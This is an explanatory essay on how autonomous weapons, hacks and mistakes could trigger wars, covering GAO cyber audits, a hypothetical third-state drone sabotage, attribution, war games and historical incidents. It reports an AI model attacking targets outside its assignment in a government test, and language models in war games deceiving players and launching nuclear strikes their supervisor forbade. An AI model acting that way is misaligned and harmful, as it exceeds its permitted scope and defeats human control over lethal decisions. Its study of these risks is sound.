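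Test organisations and officials from the National Security Agency replied that a real enemy doesn't face the testers' limits on time and money. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Defense Department officials said a determined enemy could spend months or years on a target. The teams also generally imitated attackers of low or moderate skill and didn't look for counterfeit parts. The tests probably understate what a strong state could do, at least to the weapons of that period.

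Later audits found slow progress. In 2020 GAO called the programmes' work on cybersecurity "inconsistent", according to Doubleday's *GAO* (Inside Cybersecurity, 2020). In March 2021 GAO found that some weapon contracts had unclear security requirements or none, according to *Cyber Security Requirements In Weapon System Contracts A Work In Progress* (Defense Daily). A manufacturer has little reason to build in protection that its contract doesn't mention.

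GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that fewer major programmes had completed cybersecurity assessments before key stages of development than a year earlier. Among programmes on a fast track meant to take no more than five years, four of 19 had done their assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. The low level matters more than the fall from 25% to 21%, which one more programme would have reversed. Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", the principle that a network should verify every user and device, even those already inside it.

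The 2018 audit reported what testers found, while the 2026 audit reported only whether programmes tested on time. Comparing their figures therefore can't show whether American weapons have become harder to hack since 2018. The figures do show that many programmes will find their weaknesses late, when fixing them costs more.

### How state C could make A and B fight

A *catalytic war* is a war between two states that a third party provokes. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Johnson writes that Cold War strategists mainly feared that a small nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other, but this never happened.

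Suppose states A and B dispute a strait, and state C wants B's navy to stay there, away from C's coast. A patrols the strait with autonomous drones, which are allowed to fire on boats that attack them. C's intelligence service has found a way into the company that writes the drones' software.

| When | What happens | What A can see | What B can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months before | C's agents hide code in a software update | An update that passes its tests | Nothing |
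| First night, 2:00 | During a quarrel over fishing rights, four of A's drones sink two of B's patrol boats and kill 14 sailors | Drones that fired without an order, and logs showing hostile boats | Drones with A's markings, which radar tracked from A's base |
| 2:40 | A's defence minister telephones B, blames a malfunction and promises to ground the drones | No fault that its engineers can find | The apology A would also offer after a deliberate attack |
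| 5:00 | B bombs the drone base and kills 30 people | An attack on a country that had just apologised | The end of an immediate threat |
| Day 9 | A's engineers discover the hidden code | Sabotage, by somebody | A new excuse from an enemy |
| Week 7 | A friendly intelligence service traces the code to C | Convincing evidence | Evidence from A's ally |

A's minister was honest at 2:40, but he mistook a hack for a malfunction. When A corrects itself on day 9, it sounds to B as if A's government is changing its story. By then people have died on both sides, and the result of the formula for accidental wars depends entirely on *c*, the chance that the fighting continues after the mistake is discovered.

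C needed both access to the drones and an existing dispute over the strait, which it could not create. In a quiet year, the telephone call might have been enough to prevent a war. B could also have waited. If A had landed its drones in the open before five o'clock, where B's satellites or aircraft could see them, bombing the base would not have protected anyone.

During the Cold War, strategists imagined China firing nuclear missiles so that the superpowers would destroy each other. Acton calls this fear absurd, because China would have suffered terribly from a nuclear war even as a bystander. The objection is much weaker for a limited war over a strait, which C could watch from a safe distance.

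C still has to consider what happens if it is caught. Let *s* be the chance that the plot starts a war, *G* what C gains from that war, *q* the chance that A or B eventually proves C's role, and *L* what C then loses. The plot is worthwhile only if

*s* × *G* > *q* × *L*.

With made-up values of one in ten for *s*, 10 for *G* and 50 for *L*, the left side is 1, so *q* has to be below 2%. C would need to be more than 98% sure of never being found out, since exposure would leave it with two angry enemies. Evidence that arrives too late to stop a war may therefore still deter someone from provoking it. This deterrent is weaker against a terrorist group, which has no capital city to retaliate against and may want the credit, but such a group would also find it much harder to hack the supplier.

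Acton considers it more plausible that a third state would help cause a war without intending to, and perhaps without knowing it. Several states may be spying on the same military network at once. If state A finds malicious code in its command system during a crisis with state B, it may assume that B planted the code to prepare an attack, even if state C planted it only to collect information. Working out whether code is meant for spying or sabotage can take longer than the crisis allows. Code can also spread accidentally from its target into a more sensitive system.

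Johnson adds a two-sided variant, in which the third party attacks both states and leads each to blame the other. This makes agreement harder, because each government has real evidence of an intrusion to show its public. But the hacker also has twice as many chances to leave a trace, and if the two governments compare their findings, the matching methods may expose the third party.

### How soon could anybody prove it?

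After an ordinary air raid, the markings and the flight path usually show who is responsible. With a hacked drone they point to the wrong state. Establishing who was really behind the attack, which specialists call attribution, requires evidence from inside the owner's computers, and the victim can't get at those without the owner's help. (Legal responsibility for a hacked weapon is a separate matter.)

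The owner may not know what happened either. The American tests show that crews can mistake an attack for a routine crash. Acton suggests that operators may also make the opposite mistake and blame a cyberattack for a failure caused by bad design or old parts, particularly if they would otherwise take the blame themselves. An owner who claims to have been hacked may therefore be telling the truth, lying or honestly mistaken.

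As with a claimed malfunction, the words alone prove little, because a guilty government can say them too. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if A is guilty ÷ chance of the evidence if A was hacked).

Suppose B at first thinks a deliberate attack is four times as likely as a hack. If nine in ten governments would claim to have been hacked whether or not they had been, A's claim leaves the odds at four to one. A then invites B's investigators into its control centre. If one in 20 guilty governments would risk that, and half of hacked ones would, a hacked government is ten times as likely to make the offer. The odds of a deliberate attack fall to 0.4 to one, so B should now think a hack more likely.

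Fewer than half of hacked governments might offer to let the other side investigate, because investigators from a country they may soon be fighting would learn how they control their drones and how somebody got in. Experts from a neutral country could investigate instead, but they would need time to travel and to earn both sides' trust.

Hackers can also plant false clues. Malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korean hackers. Within about a month, researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that one of these traces was forged. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

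That case supports people who think the attribution problem is exaggerated. A clever hacker can forge one clue but will struggle to make all the clues agree. Investigators can compare code, servers and working habits with earlier attacks, and intelligence agencies may already have been watching the hackers' networks. B's analysts might also look at the politics and ask why A would start a war the week before its own elections, or notice that C's fleet had put to sea a day early.

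But even good investigators need time, and Acton notes that political decisions may come before they finish. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, the United States discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. White House official Richard Clarke said the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible, but the culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The hack killed nobody, and the United States did not go to war over it. A government that had lost 14 sailors would have been under much more pressure to act on its first guess.

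Whether attribution comes in time depends on how long the victim can wait, as well as on how fast the forensic work goes. If the drones are on the ground and nobody else is dying, B can wait seven weeks for an answer with little military harm, though the delay may hurt its leaders politically. If more drones are on their way, even an answer within an hour is too late. Acton adds that leaders who know they are unsure may respond with less force, which would make a mistake easier to correct.

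### What AI had changed by late 2026

Finding a flaw in unfamiliar software and turning it into a working attack used to require skilled people and often took them weeks. Language models now do part of this work. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that recent models scored above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks.

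OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, was its first to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The April 2025 version of the company's rules reserved that level for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

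The Institute tested Astra in a simulation before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

Neither the Institute nor OpenAI tested attacks on fielded weapons. These weapons often use unusual hardware, closed networks and software that outsiders have never seen, so attacks that work on ordinary computer systems may not work on them. The companies that supply the weapons are easier to reach, because they use ordinary office networks and, like the weapons, a lot of commercial and open-source code. AI therefore probably helps an intruder most with the route C used.

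Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. That may be enough to protect a website, whose owner can install a repair the same day, but weapons take much longer to repair. Officials on one programme told GAO in 2018 that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but fully testing an update could take months because a bad one might crash an aircraft. Some weapons could receive updates only when they returned to particular places. If AI helps everyone find flaws faster and armies still need months to install repairs, attackers gain more than defenders.

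AI may also make such an attack easier for groups that couldn't manage one today, as Johnson expects. They would need a capable model without its safeguards, and they would still need access to a weapon or its supplier.

Unrequested attacks like those in the Institute's simulation also make it harder to establish who is responsible. Investigators normally look for the government or group that wanted an attack. If an AI system broke into a weapons supplier while carrying out an unrelated task, they might trace the intrusion to the right computers and still find nobody who had ordered it. The company that ran the system would then have to convince the neighbouring country that was struck that the drone's owner had not ordered the strike and that no one had ordered the hack.

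## What have war games and experiments found?

Researchers use war games to study how wars begin. Players act as commanders or governments in an invented crisis. A war game can show that a decision is plausible, and the players' arguments help explain it, but the game cannot predict what a real government would do. Most games about drones and automated weapons concern the third link in the chain from incident to war, the decision to respond with force (*r* in the formula for accidental wars).

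### Automated forces in the Pacific

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a war game that RAND, an American non-profit research institute, held with automated forces in the Pacific. Players could choose how autonomous their systems were, and they used this choice to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

Using autonomy as a signal is risky. An admiral who lets his ships fire on their own wants his rival to see that he is serious. If the rival misses the signal or doesn't back down, the ships may fire before the admiral can change his mind. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm things down. A captain who sees a rival ship turn slowly away may take it as an offer to stop, but software that checks only the ship's type and range would still treat it as a target.

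RAND calls its report exploratory. One game shows that players can lose control in this way, but not how often they would. The game also had no comparison group, so forces under closer human control might have escalated too.

### A Predator or a crew of four

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) did use a comparison group, and its results seem to point the other way. Lin-Greenberg randomly divided 28 people with American military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to the same event. Katunia, a fictional country, had used a missile to shoot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over neighbouring Dakastan, an American ally. He told four teams that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

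None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike on Katunia, and all three of the other teams did. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance of this exact split would be one in 35. That is fairly strong evidence for such a small experiment, though Lin-Greenberg relies more on what the players said.

The drone teams joked about the loss. One player suggested sending Katunia a bill, and that player's team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams still wanted to discourage further attacks, so they proposed diplomatic protests, a threat of sanctions, fighter escorts and a show of force. The teams that had lost a crew were angrier, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. But they mostly argued about how to prevent the next attack and avoid looking weak, and they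 tried to pick targets that would limit the risk of a wider war, such as the single missile site one team chose.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the rival had shot down a drone than when it had shot down a crewed aircraft. The difference remained even when the pilot had survived, so deaths alone do not explain it.

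All the players and officers were American, and the games did not include the politicians who would normally decide on a strike. No team played Katunia, so nobody found out what it would have done after losing its missile site.

### An absent crew and an absent decision

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different features of a weapon. Lin-Greenberg tested what happens when an aircraft has no crew. His Predator was unarmed and remotely piloted, and people had half an hour to decide how to respond to its loss. In RAND's game, some forces could act without waiting for a human decision. A government may be willing to ignore the loss of a drone, but such forces could return fire before it decides.

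Lin-Greenberg found restraint when the target was a machine. In the case of the border drone that sinks a patrol boat, the machine is the attacker and six sailors are dead. The neighbour's position is closer to that of the three teams that lost a crew, all of which chose force. Lin-Greenberg's findings are therefore reassuring about drones that shoot down other drones, but not about drones that kill people.

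The studies agree that uncrewed systems may be worse than crewed ones at deterring an attack. RAND reached this conclusion, and a further game by Lin-Greenberg suggested that leaders are readier to shoot down a drone if they expect no retaliation. If a rival attacks three times as many drones as it would crewed aircraft, and each attack is a third as likely to bring retaliation, the expected number of retaliations stays the same. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that a country may lose patience after repeated losses, particularly if it has few drones.

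### Threats that a computer would carry out

RAND's players used autonomy to show resolve. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether this would impress the other side, using the extreme case of an automated nuclear threat. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage.

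The Soviet Union built a similar system, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the leadership, it would give an officer in a bunker the authority to launch. The officer would still make the final decision, and the system was meant to guarantee retaliation, not to support an invasion.

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he decides whether to launch. In the other, artificial intelligence launches automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The table shows how the automated threat changed people's answers.

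| Sample | Chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up by 12.3 percentage points | Down; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Up by over 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Up | Down, but the change was not statistically significant | Up |
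| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant change, about 39% in both versions | Down by about 9 points | No significant change |

The politicians thought a computer no more likely than Putin to launch, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. That explanation works only if the politicians disliked uncertainty itself, because somebody who weighed a 39% chance of disaster against the value of defending Estonia would make the same choice whether they faced Putin or the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that politicians might find it easier to justify backing down from a kind of machine nobody had faced before.

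The result could also be partly luck. The study tested three outcomes on the politicians, and only one gave a clear result. If there were no real effect, a result at least that strong would appear about 2% of the time in a single test, but about 6% of the time in at least one of three independent tests. Each politician also saw both versions of the story, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that defends such designs.

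Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes "meaningful but modest" in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay about the experiment. They add that a real government would struggle to prove its system was on, because it would not show a rival the source code and would have a reason to bluff. The experiment left out this difficulty, since respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

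The most worrying result for accidental war is the public's fear of an accidental launch. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear might help the government making the threat, because a frightened opponent is more likely to back down. A leader could then want an automated system partly because people expect it to go wrong. It is unknown whether the same applies to conventional weapons. A drone that might sink a boat by mistake is much less frightening than a nuclear missile, so a government would probably gain less by threatening to lose control of it.

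### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

One experiment is much closer to the patrol-boat case, because an autonomous weapon goes wrong partway through. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government or academic research. The participants formed 48 teams, each advising the American president during a fictional crisis with China in 2026. Many small vessels of China's maritime militia had gathered near an American aircraft carrier and its escorts.

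In the first round, teams set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had been trained. In the second round, the president had used the weapon, whatever the team had advised, and a misfire had caused casualties among the militia. The teams then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

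China's attitude significantly affected what the teams chose. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This suggests that people may not restrict a weapon more tightly just because they know it is less accurate. But comparing two groups of about 24 teams can reveal only a large effect. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other chose an action, the gap could easily be due to chance.

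The players were also on the side that had fired. They had been told that the weapon hadn't worked as intended, whereas the Chinese government would have had to decide whether to believe that. The game therefore provides some evidence about how a weapon's owner behaves after an accident, but none about whether the victim retaliates.

Lamparth and colleagues gave the same crisis to OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, a single model wrote the discussion of a six-person team and then chose the team's actions. Each model played 80 games in the main comparison. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the people did. The number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

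Those totals can mislead because they give every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was more likely than the two newer models to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the AI weapon operate fully automatically. The models were not simply more aggressive than the experts. In the first round, all three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon, though only to pick targets.

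The researchers ran the game with and without the president's three priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Including them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire and to use the AI weapon, and made the two newer models less likely to choose some of the options for holding fire. These responses may be reasonable, since the first two priorities favour shooting early and avoiding escalation came last. Adding "avoid escalation" to the end of a prompt may not make a model more cautious.

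The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether they had to write out the team's discussion first or only name its actions. But describing the imaginary players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what a team did. The researchers say the simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", with little of the disagreement that Lin-Greenberg recorded among real officers. A simulated team may never consider waiting if no one argues against an immediate strike, as a cyber operations officer repeatedly did in one of Lin-Greenberg's teams before his colleagues overruled him.

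### Language models as national leaders

Long before language models existed, computers seemed to use nuclear weapons too readily in war games. Early American attempts to replace human players with computer models produced more "rational" play and more nuclear strikes, according to research that Lamparth and colleagues cite.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises an influential 2024 experiment, led by Juan-Pablo Rivera, that put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model worked out the consequences of each decision. All five showed a statistically significant rise in escalation at the start, and some later jumps were sudden and hard to predict.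 Peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most models occasionally chose violence or a nuclear strike.

Results like these depend heavily on how researchers score escalation. Lin-Greenberg used a simple ranking, with an airstrike above a show of force and a show of force above a diplomatic protest. To calculate an average, researchers must also give each action a number. Suppose each peace offer scores −1 and a nuclear strike scores 100. A leader who makes 99 peace offers and launches one nuclear strike gets a total of 1, almost the same as a leader who does nothing. For rare disasters, the share of games with at least one nuclear strike is a better measure than the average score.

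Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Fujimoto and Benz report that models took catastrophic actions and deceived others without being told to, and that better reasoning did not remove the problem. Some models launched nuclear strikes that their supervisor had forbidden, which in a real government would be an unauthorised attack. This is more serious than a general tendency to escalate, because officials often assume that they can restrain an AI system by telling it what not to do.

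The most widely reported result came in February 2026 from Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had AI models play out nuclear crises. The models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). A *New York Post* headline said that "bloodthirsty" AI models were more willing than people to start a nuclear war, and the AI Frontiers commentary calls that headline accurate.

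A model can launch a nuclear strike in 95% of simulations even if the chance at each decision is small, because small chances add up over many decisions, as with the border drones' errors. In a made-up example where each decision has an independent 3% chance of being a nuclear strike, a game of 100 decisions would include a strike about 95% of the time, and a game of ten decisions about 26% of the time. A longer game can therefore make the same model look far more dangerous. Real crises also involve many decisions, so a small chance at each one is still alarming. Any comparison with people would have to use the same game, number of turns and available actions. Lamparth and colleagues made such a comparison for a smaller crisis, with mixed results.

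### What a simulated president can and cannot show

A language model that plays a president writes text about what a leader might do. The software in an attack drone usually has a much narrower task, such as identifying whether a shape in a camera image is a truck. Any decision to escalate would come from rules that its programmers wrote. Payne's 95% is therefore not evidence of how often a drone will fire on the wrong boat, or of whether two swarms of drones would start a flash war.

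Simulated wars also kill no one, and a model that launches a nuclear strike can start again in the next game. Human players share this problem to some extent. Real governments can spend a week doing very little, but a game played that way would be dull. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, war games give people a strong bias towards action that doesn't exist in reality, and most studies use only a few games with many uncontrolled variables.

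Language models partly solve the shortage of war games, because a researcher can run hundreds in a day. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such simulations could test theories of nuclear strategy, which rest on a handful of historical crises and limited war games. The simulations might well expose a hidden assumption in a theory. But a thousand games with one model all reflect that model's tendencies, unlike a thousand games with different people. More runs give a more precise estimate of what the model does, without making it behave any more like a real cabinet.

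The simulations matter mainly because armed forces are adopting language models for planning. Fujimoto and Benz describe command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Its makers include defence contractors that have partnered with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz expect those companies' most advanced models to end up in military tools. The Pentagon plans to link its command networks, including those that control nuclear weapons, and to use AI to analyse incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions.

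A model that advises officials can cause harm without launching anything. After the patrol boat sinks, the neighbour's defence staff might ask one for a list of responses, and it might put an airstrike first and a telephone call fourth. Ministers could still choose the telephone call, but they are angry and have only an hour, and automation bias may lead tired officials to accept the first item on the list. If the drone's owner is consulting a similar model, it may also recommend force that same night. A simulated crisis is a fairly direct test of how a model would perform as an adviser, but not of how a drone's targeting software would perform.

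## Have accidents with weapons led to war before?

Governments' responses to real accidents are a better test than war games, because players in a war game know that nobody will die. At least one large war began with shots that no government is known to have ordered, though the two states were already close to fighting. Many other accidents, including one that killed 290 people, did not lead to war.

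The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey thinks accidents do not explain why wars begin. In *The Causes of War*, first published in 1973 and updated in 2025, he writes that "no wars are unintended or 'accidental'", although their length and bloodiness often are. Lehmann explains in *The Paradoxes of War* that, in Blainey's account, the leaders of 1914 acted deliberately but thought the outcome would depend on skill when it really depended on chance. Blainey finds that most nations enter wars too optimistic, with each side expecting to win. According to a Hoover Institution review, he checked the accident theory and several others against the historical record and rejected them all. On this view, an accident can at most give leaders a pretext for war.

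Part of the disagreement is about what "accidental war" means. The definition above requires only the trigger to be accidental. Blainey means a war that nobody chose at any stage, and there may never have been one. The harder question is whether a war would have happened without the accident.

### Three wars that followed a mistake

On 15 February 1898 the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 men. A US Navy inquiry blamed a mine, and by late April the United States was at war with Spain. A 1976 Navy study concluded that a coal fire beside the ship's ammunition was the more likely cause. But the two countries were already quarrelling over Spain's rule in Cuba, and the US government had nearly ten weeks to consider its response, which fits well with Blainey's view that wars do not start by accident.

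In the Gulf of Tonkin on 4 August 1964, two American destroyers reported a torpedo attack that almost certainly never happened. Their crews had misread sonar and radar at night, two days after a real attack. The commander on the scene cabled his doubts within hours, but President Johnson still ordered air strikes on North Vietnam that night. His officials had drafted a resolution authorising force months earlier.

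The Marco Polo Bridge incident is harder for Blainey to explain. On 7 July 1937 Japanese troops on a night exercise near Beijing heard shots and found that one of their soldiers was missing. He soon came back, but by then the Japanese were demanding to search a nearby town, and fighting broke out. Local commanders agreed on a truce within days, but both governments sent reinforcements, and the war that followed lasted until 1945. Historians still disagree about who fired first.

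Blainey could reply that Japan's leaders chose to send more divisions because they expected a short war. But some senior officers in Tokyo opposed fighting China because they wanted to prepare for a war with the Soviet Union. Without the shots at the bridge, they might have won that argument, at least for a time. An accident can therefore affect when a war starts, and perhaps whether it starts, even if leaders make every later decision on purpose.

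### Sagan and the bear

For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons and found a series of "close calls", accidents that did not end in war.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots had been told there would be no practice alerts, so they thought war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

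Sagan used such cases to test Perrow's theory of normal accidents against the more hopeful idea of high-reliability organisations. People who trust the safeguards can point out that no aircraft took off, but Sagan answers that luck and individual good sense, which no procedure had provided for, often prevented disaster. In *On the Brink*, his 2013 review of a history of nuclear accidents for The American Scholar, he doubted that fallible people in imperfect organisations could create an infallible arsenal. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014) makes a similar argument about the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and control a launch.

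None of Sagan's close calls became a war, so they don't refute Blainey. But Blainey's evidence comes from wars in which leaders had time to choose whether to fight, so it is a less reliable guide to cases where a weapon fires before leaders can meet.

### Five missiles on a screen

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered false alarms from its satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real.

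In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system warned that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. He later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Relations between the two countries were terrible at the time, as a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

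Petrov couldn't launch anything, and if he had passed on the warning, senior officers would probably have waited for the radars to confirm it, so popular accounts overstate his role when they say he saved the world. But those officers would have had less time than he did, and they knew less about the system's faults. The software had rated the warning as highly reliable. A program that relied on that rating would have treated the warning as real, though a better one could also have required radar confirmation.

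### An airliner and an empty drone

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting small Iranian boats in Iranian waters when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the military also used. The cruiser's crew wrongly linked the plane with an identification signal from a fighter and told the captain it was descending towards the ship. He decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing that it might be a threat. All 290 people on board the plane died.

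The ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing. The captain of a nearby American frigate had judged it harmless, but he assumed the cruiser's crew knew something he didn't. This case supports the argument for machines better than the Patriot shootdowns do, because software that used the recorded altitude might not have fired. It would still have received the same confusing identification signal, however.

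Many Iranian leaders believed the attack was deliberate, but Iran didn't go to war with the United States over it. Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of fighting Iraq, and two weeks after the attack it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution. Some historians think the shootdown hastened that decision, because Iran's leaders feared the United States was about to join the war against them. Blainey would expect such restraint from a government that had no hope of winning. The United States expressed regret, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without accepting legal liability.

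In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace. Iran fired on purpose, so the case shows only how a government responds to losing a drone. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets and then cancelled them, by his own account ten minutes beforehand, after asking how many people would die. He was told 150, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone.

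Iran also said it had spared a crewed American aircraft flying nearby with 35 people on board. Both decisions resemble those of Lin-Greenberg's players, who reacted much more calmly to losing a Predator than to losing a crew. But the United States still responded with sanctions and, reportedly, a cyberattack on Iranian military computers that week.

### A missile lands in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile, reportedly a BrahMos, during maintenance. It flew for about seven minutes and came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, 124 kilometres inside the border. It carried no explosive warhead, and nobody died. An Indian inquiry found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them.

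Pakistan's air force tracked the missile but had only a few minutes to identify it. According to press reports, Pakistan prepared a similar missile to fire back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. A single missile without a warhead made little sense as an attack, and the two countries were not in a crisis.

Communication between India and Pakistan did little to prevent a war. Pakistan complained that India hadn't used the military hotline, and India took two days to publicly admit the launch, by which time Pakistan had already announced it. If the missile had carried a warhead and hit a barracks, India's silence would have made the launch look deliberate.

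### Drones and missiles over NATO

Since 2025, weapons from the war in Ukraine have entered NATO airspace much more often. Frederic Lemieux, a professor who reviewed the incidents for The Conversation, counted six violations attributed to Russia in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 25 in 2026 up to 20 November, according to EuroZprávy.cz's *Situace v Evropě se dramaticky vyostřila, ukazuje analýza dat* (2026). He relied partly on news reports and NATO press releases, so closer attention to such incidents may explain some of the rise.

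Governments have rarely agreed on why such incidents happened. On the night of 9 September 2025, 21 drones entered Poland. NATO jets shot some of them down, and Poland closed airports in Warsaw, Rzeszów and Lublin. Poland called the incursion deliberate, Russia denied having targets there, and Belarus suggested that jamming had sent the drones off course. President Trump said it could have been a mistake.

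Many of the drones that enter the Baltic states' airspace are Ukrainian. Over about 48 hours in March 2026, drones aimed at Russian oil ports came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and one hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that officials and analysts suspected Russian jamming and false satellite signals, but couldn't tell whether Russia was steering the drones into the Baltic states or only protecting its ports. Some targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, far enough for small navigation errors to grow. Western officials called the incidents accidents, but Russian media claimed that the Baltic states had let Ukraine use their airspace.

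On 19 May a Romanian jet on a training flight shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia, about 15 minutes after it crossed the border. Ukraine apologised the same day, and both Ukraine and Estonia blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). Estonia could easily accept the apology because the two governments are friends. Even so, Latvia's government had resigned the week before over its handling of earlier incursions.

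Others can misidentify a drone's owner. After NATO shot down a drone over Latvia on 14 August, LBC's *Nato jets scrambled as alliance forced to shoot down 'Russian suicide drone'* named Russia in its headline but said in the article that the drone was probably Ukrainian. LBC also reports that Russia's neighbours feared a "false flag" attack, in which Moscow would hit a dam or power plant with Ukrainian drones. On 11 November a drone crossed all three Baltic states. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) describes the failed attempts to shoot it down over Lithuania, and UNN's *The Baltic states declared an air raid alert over an unidentified drone* reports that the drone's origin was unknown.

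One of the most dangerous cases occurred in November 2022, when a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Many people at first suspected Russia. By the next day, Polish and NATO leaders were saying that it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile, which investigators later confirmed. If Poland had struck Russia that evening, it would have attacked a country that hadn't fired the missile.

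On 20 November 2026, three Russian weapons crashed in south-eastern Poland during a large attack on Ukraine. Early reports described two missiles and a drone, but investigators identified all three as Kh-101 cruise missiles, according to UA.News' *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* (2026). One exploded less than 100 kilometres from a military exercise by Ukraine's allies, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, called it a deliberate provocation. He may be right, but that distance would be a large miss if the exercise was the target. The missiles were newly made, but this shows only that Russia was using new stock.

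NATO had given a Swedish fighter pilot permission to shoot at one of the objects. The Greek newspaper Proto Thema reports that he held his fire because he couldn't identify it in the bad weather, either by eye or with his sensors. That was a sensible choice, but it let a probable cruise missile fly on over a populated country.

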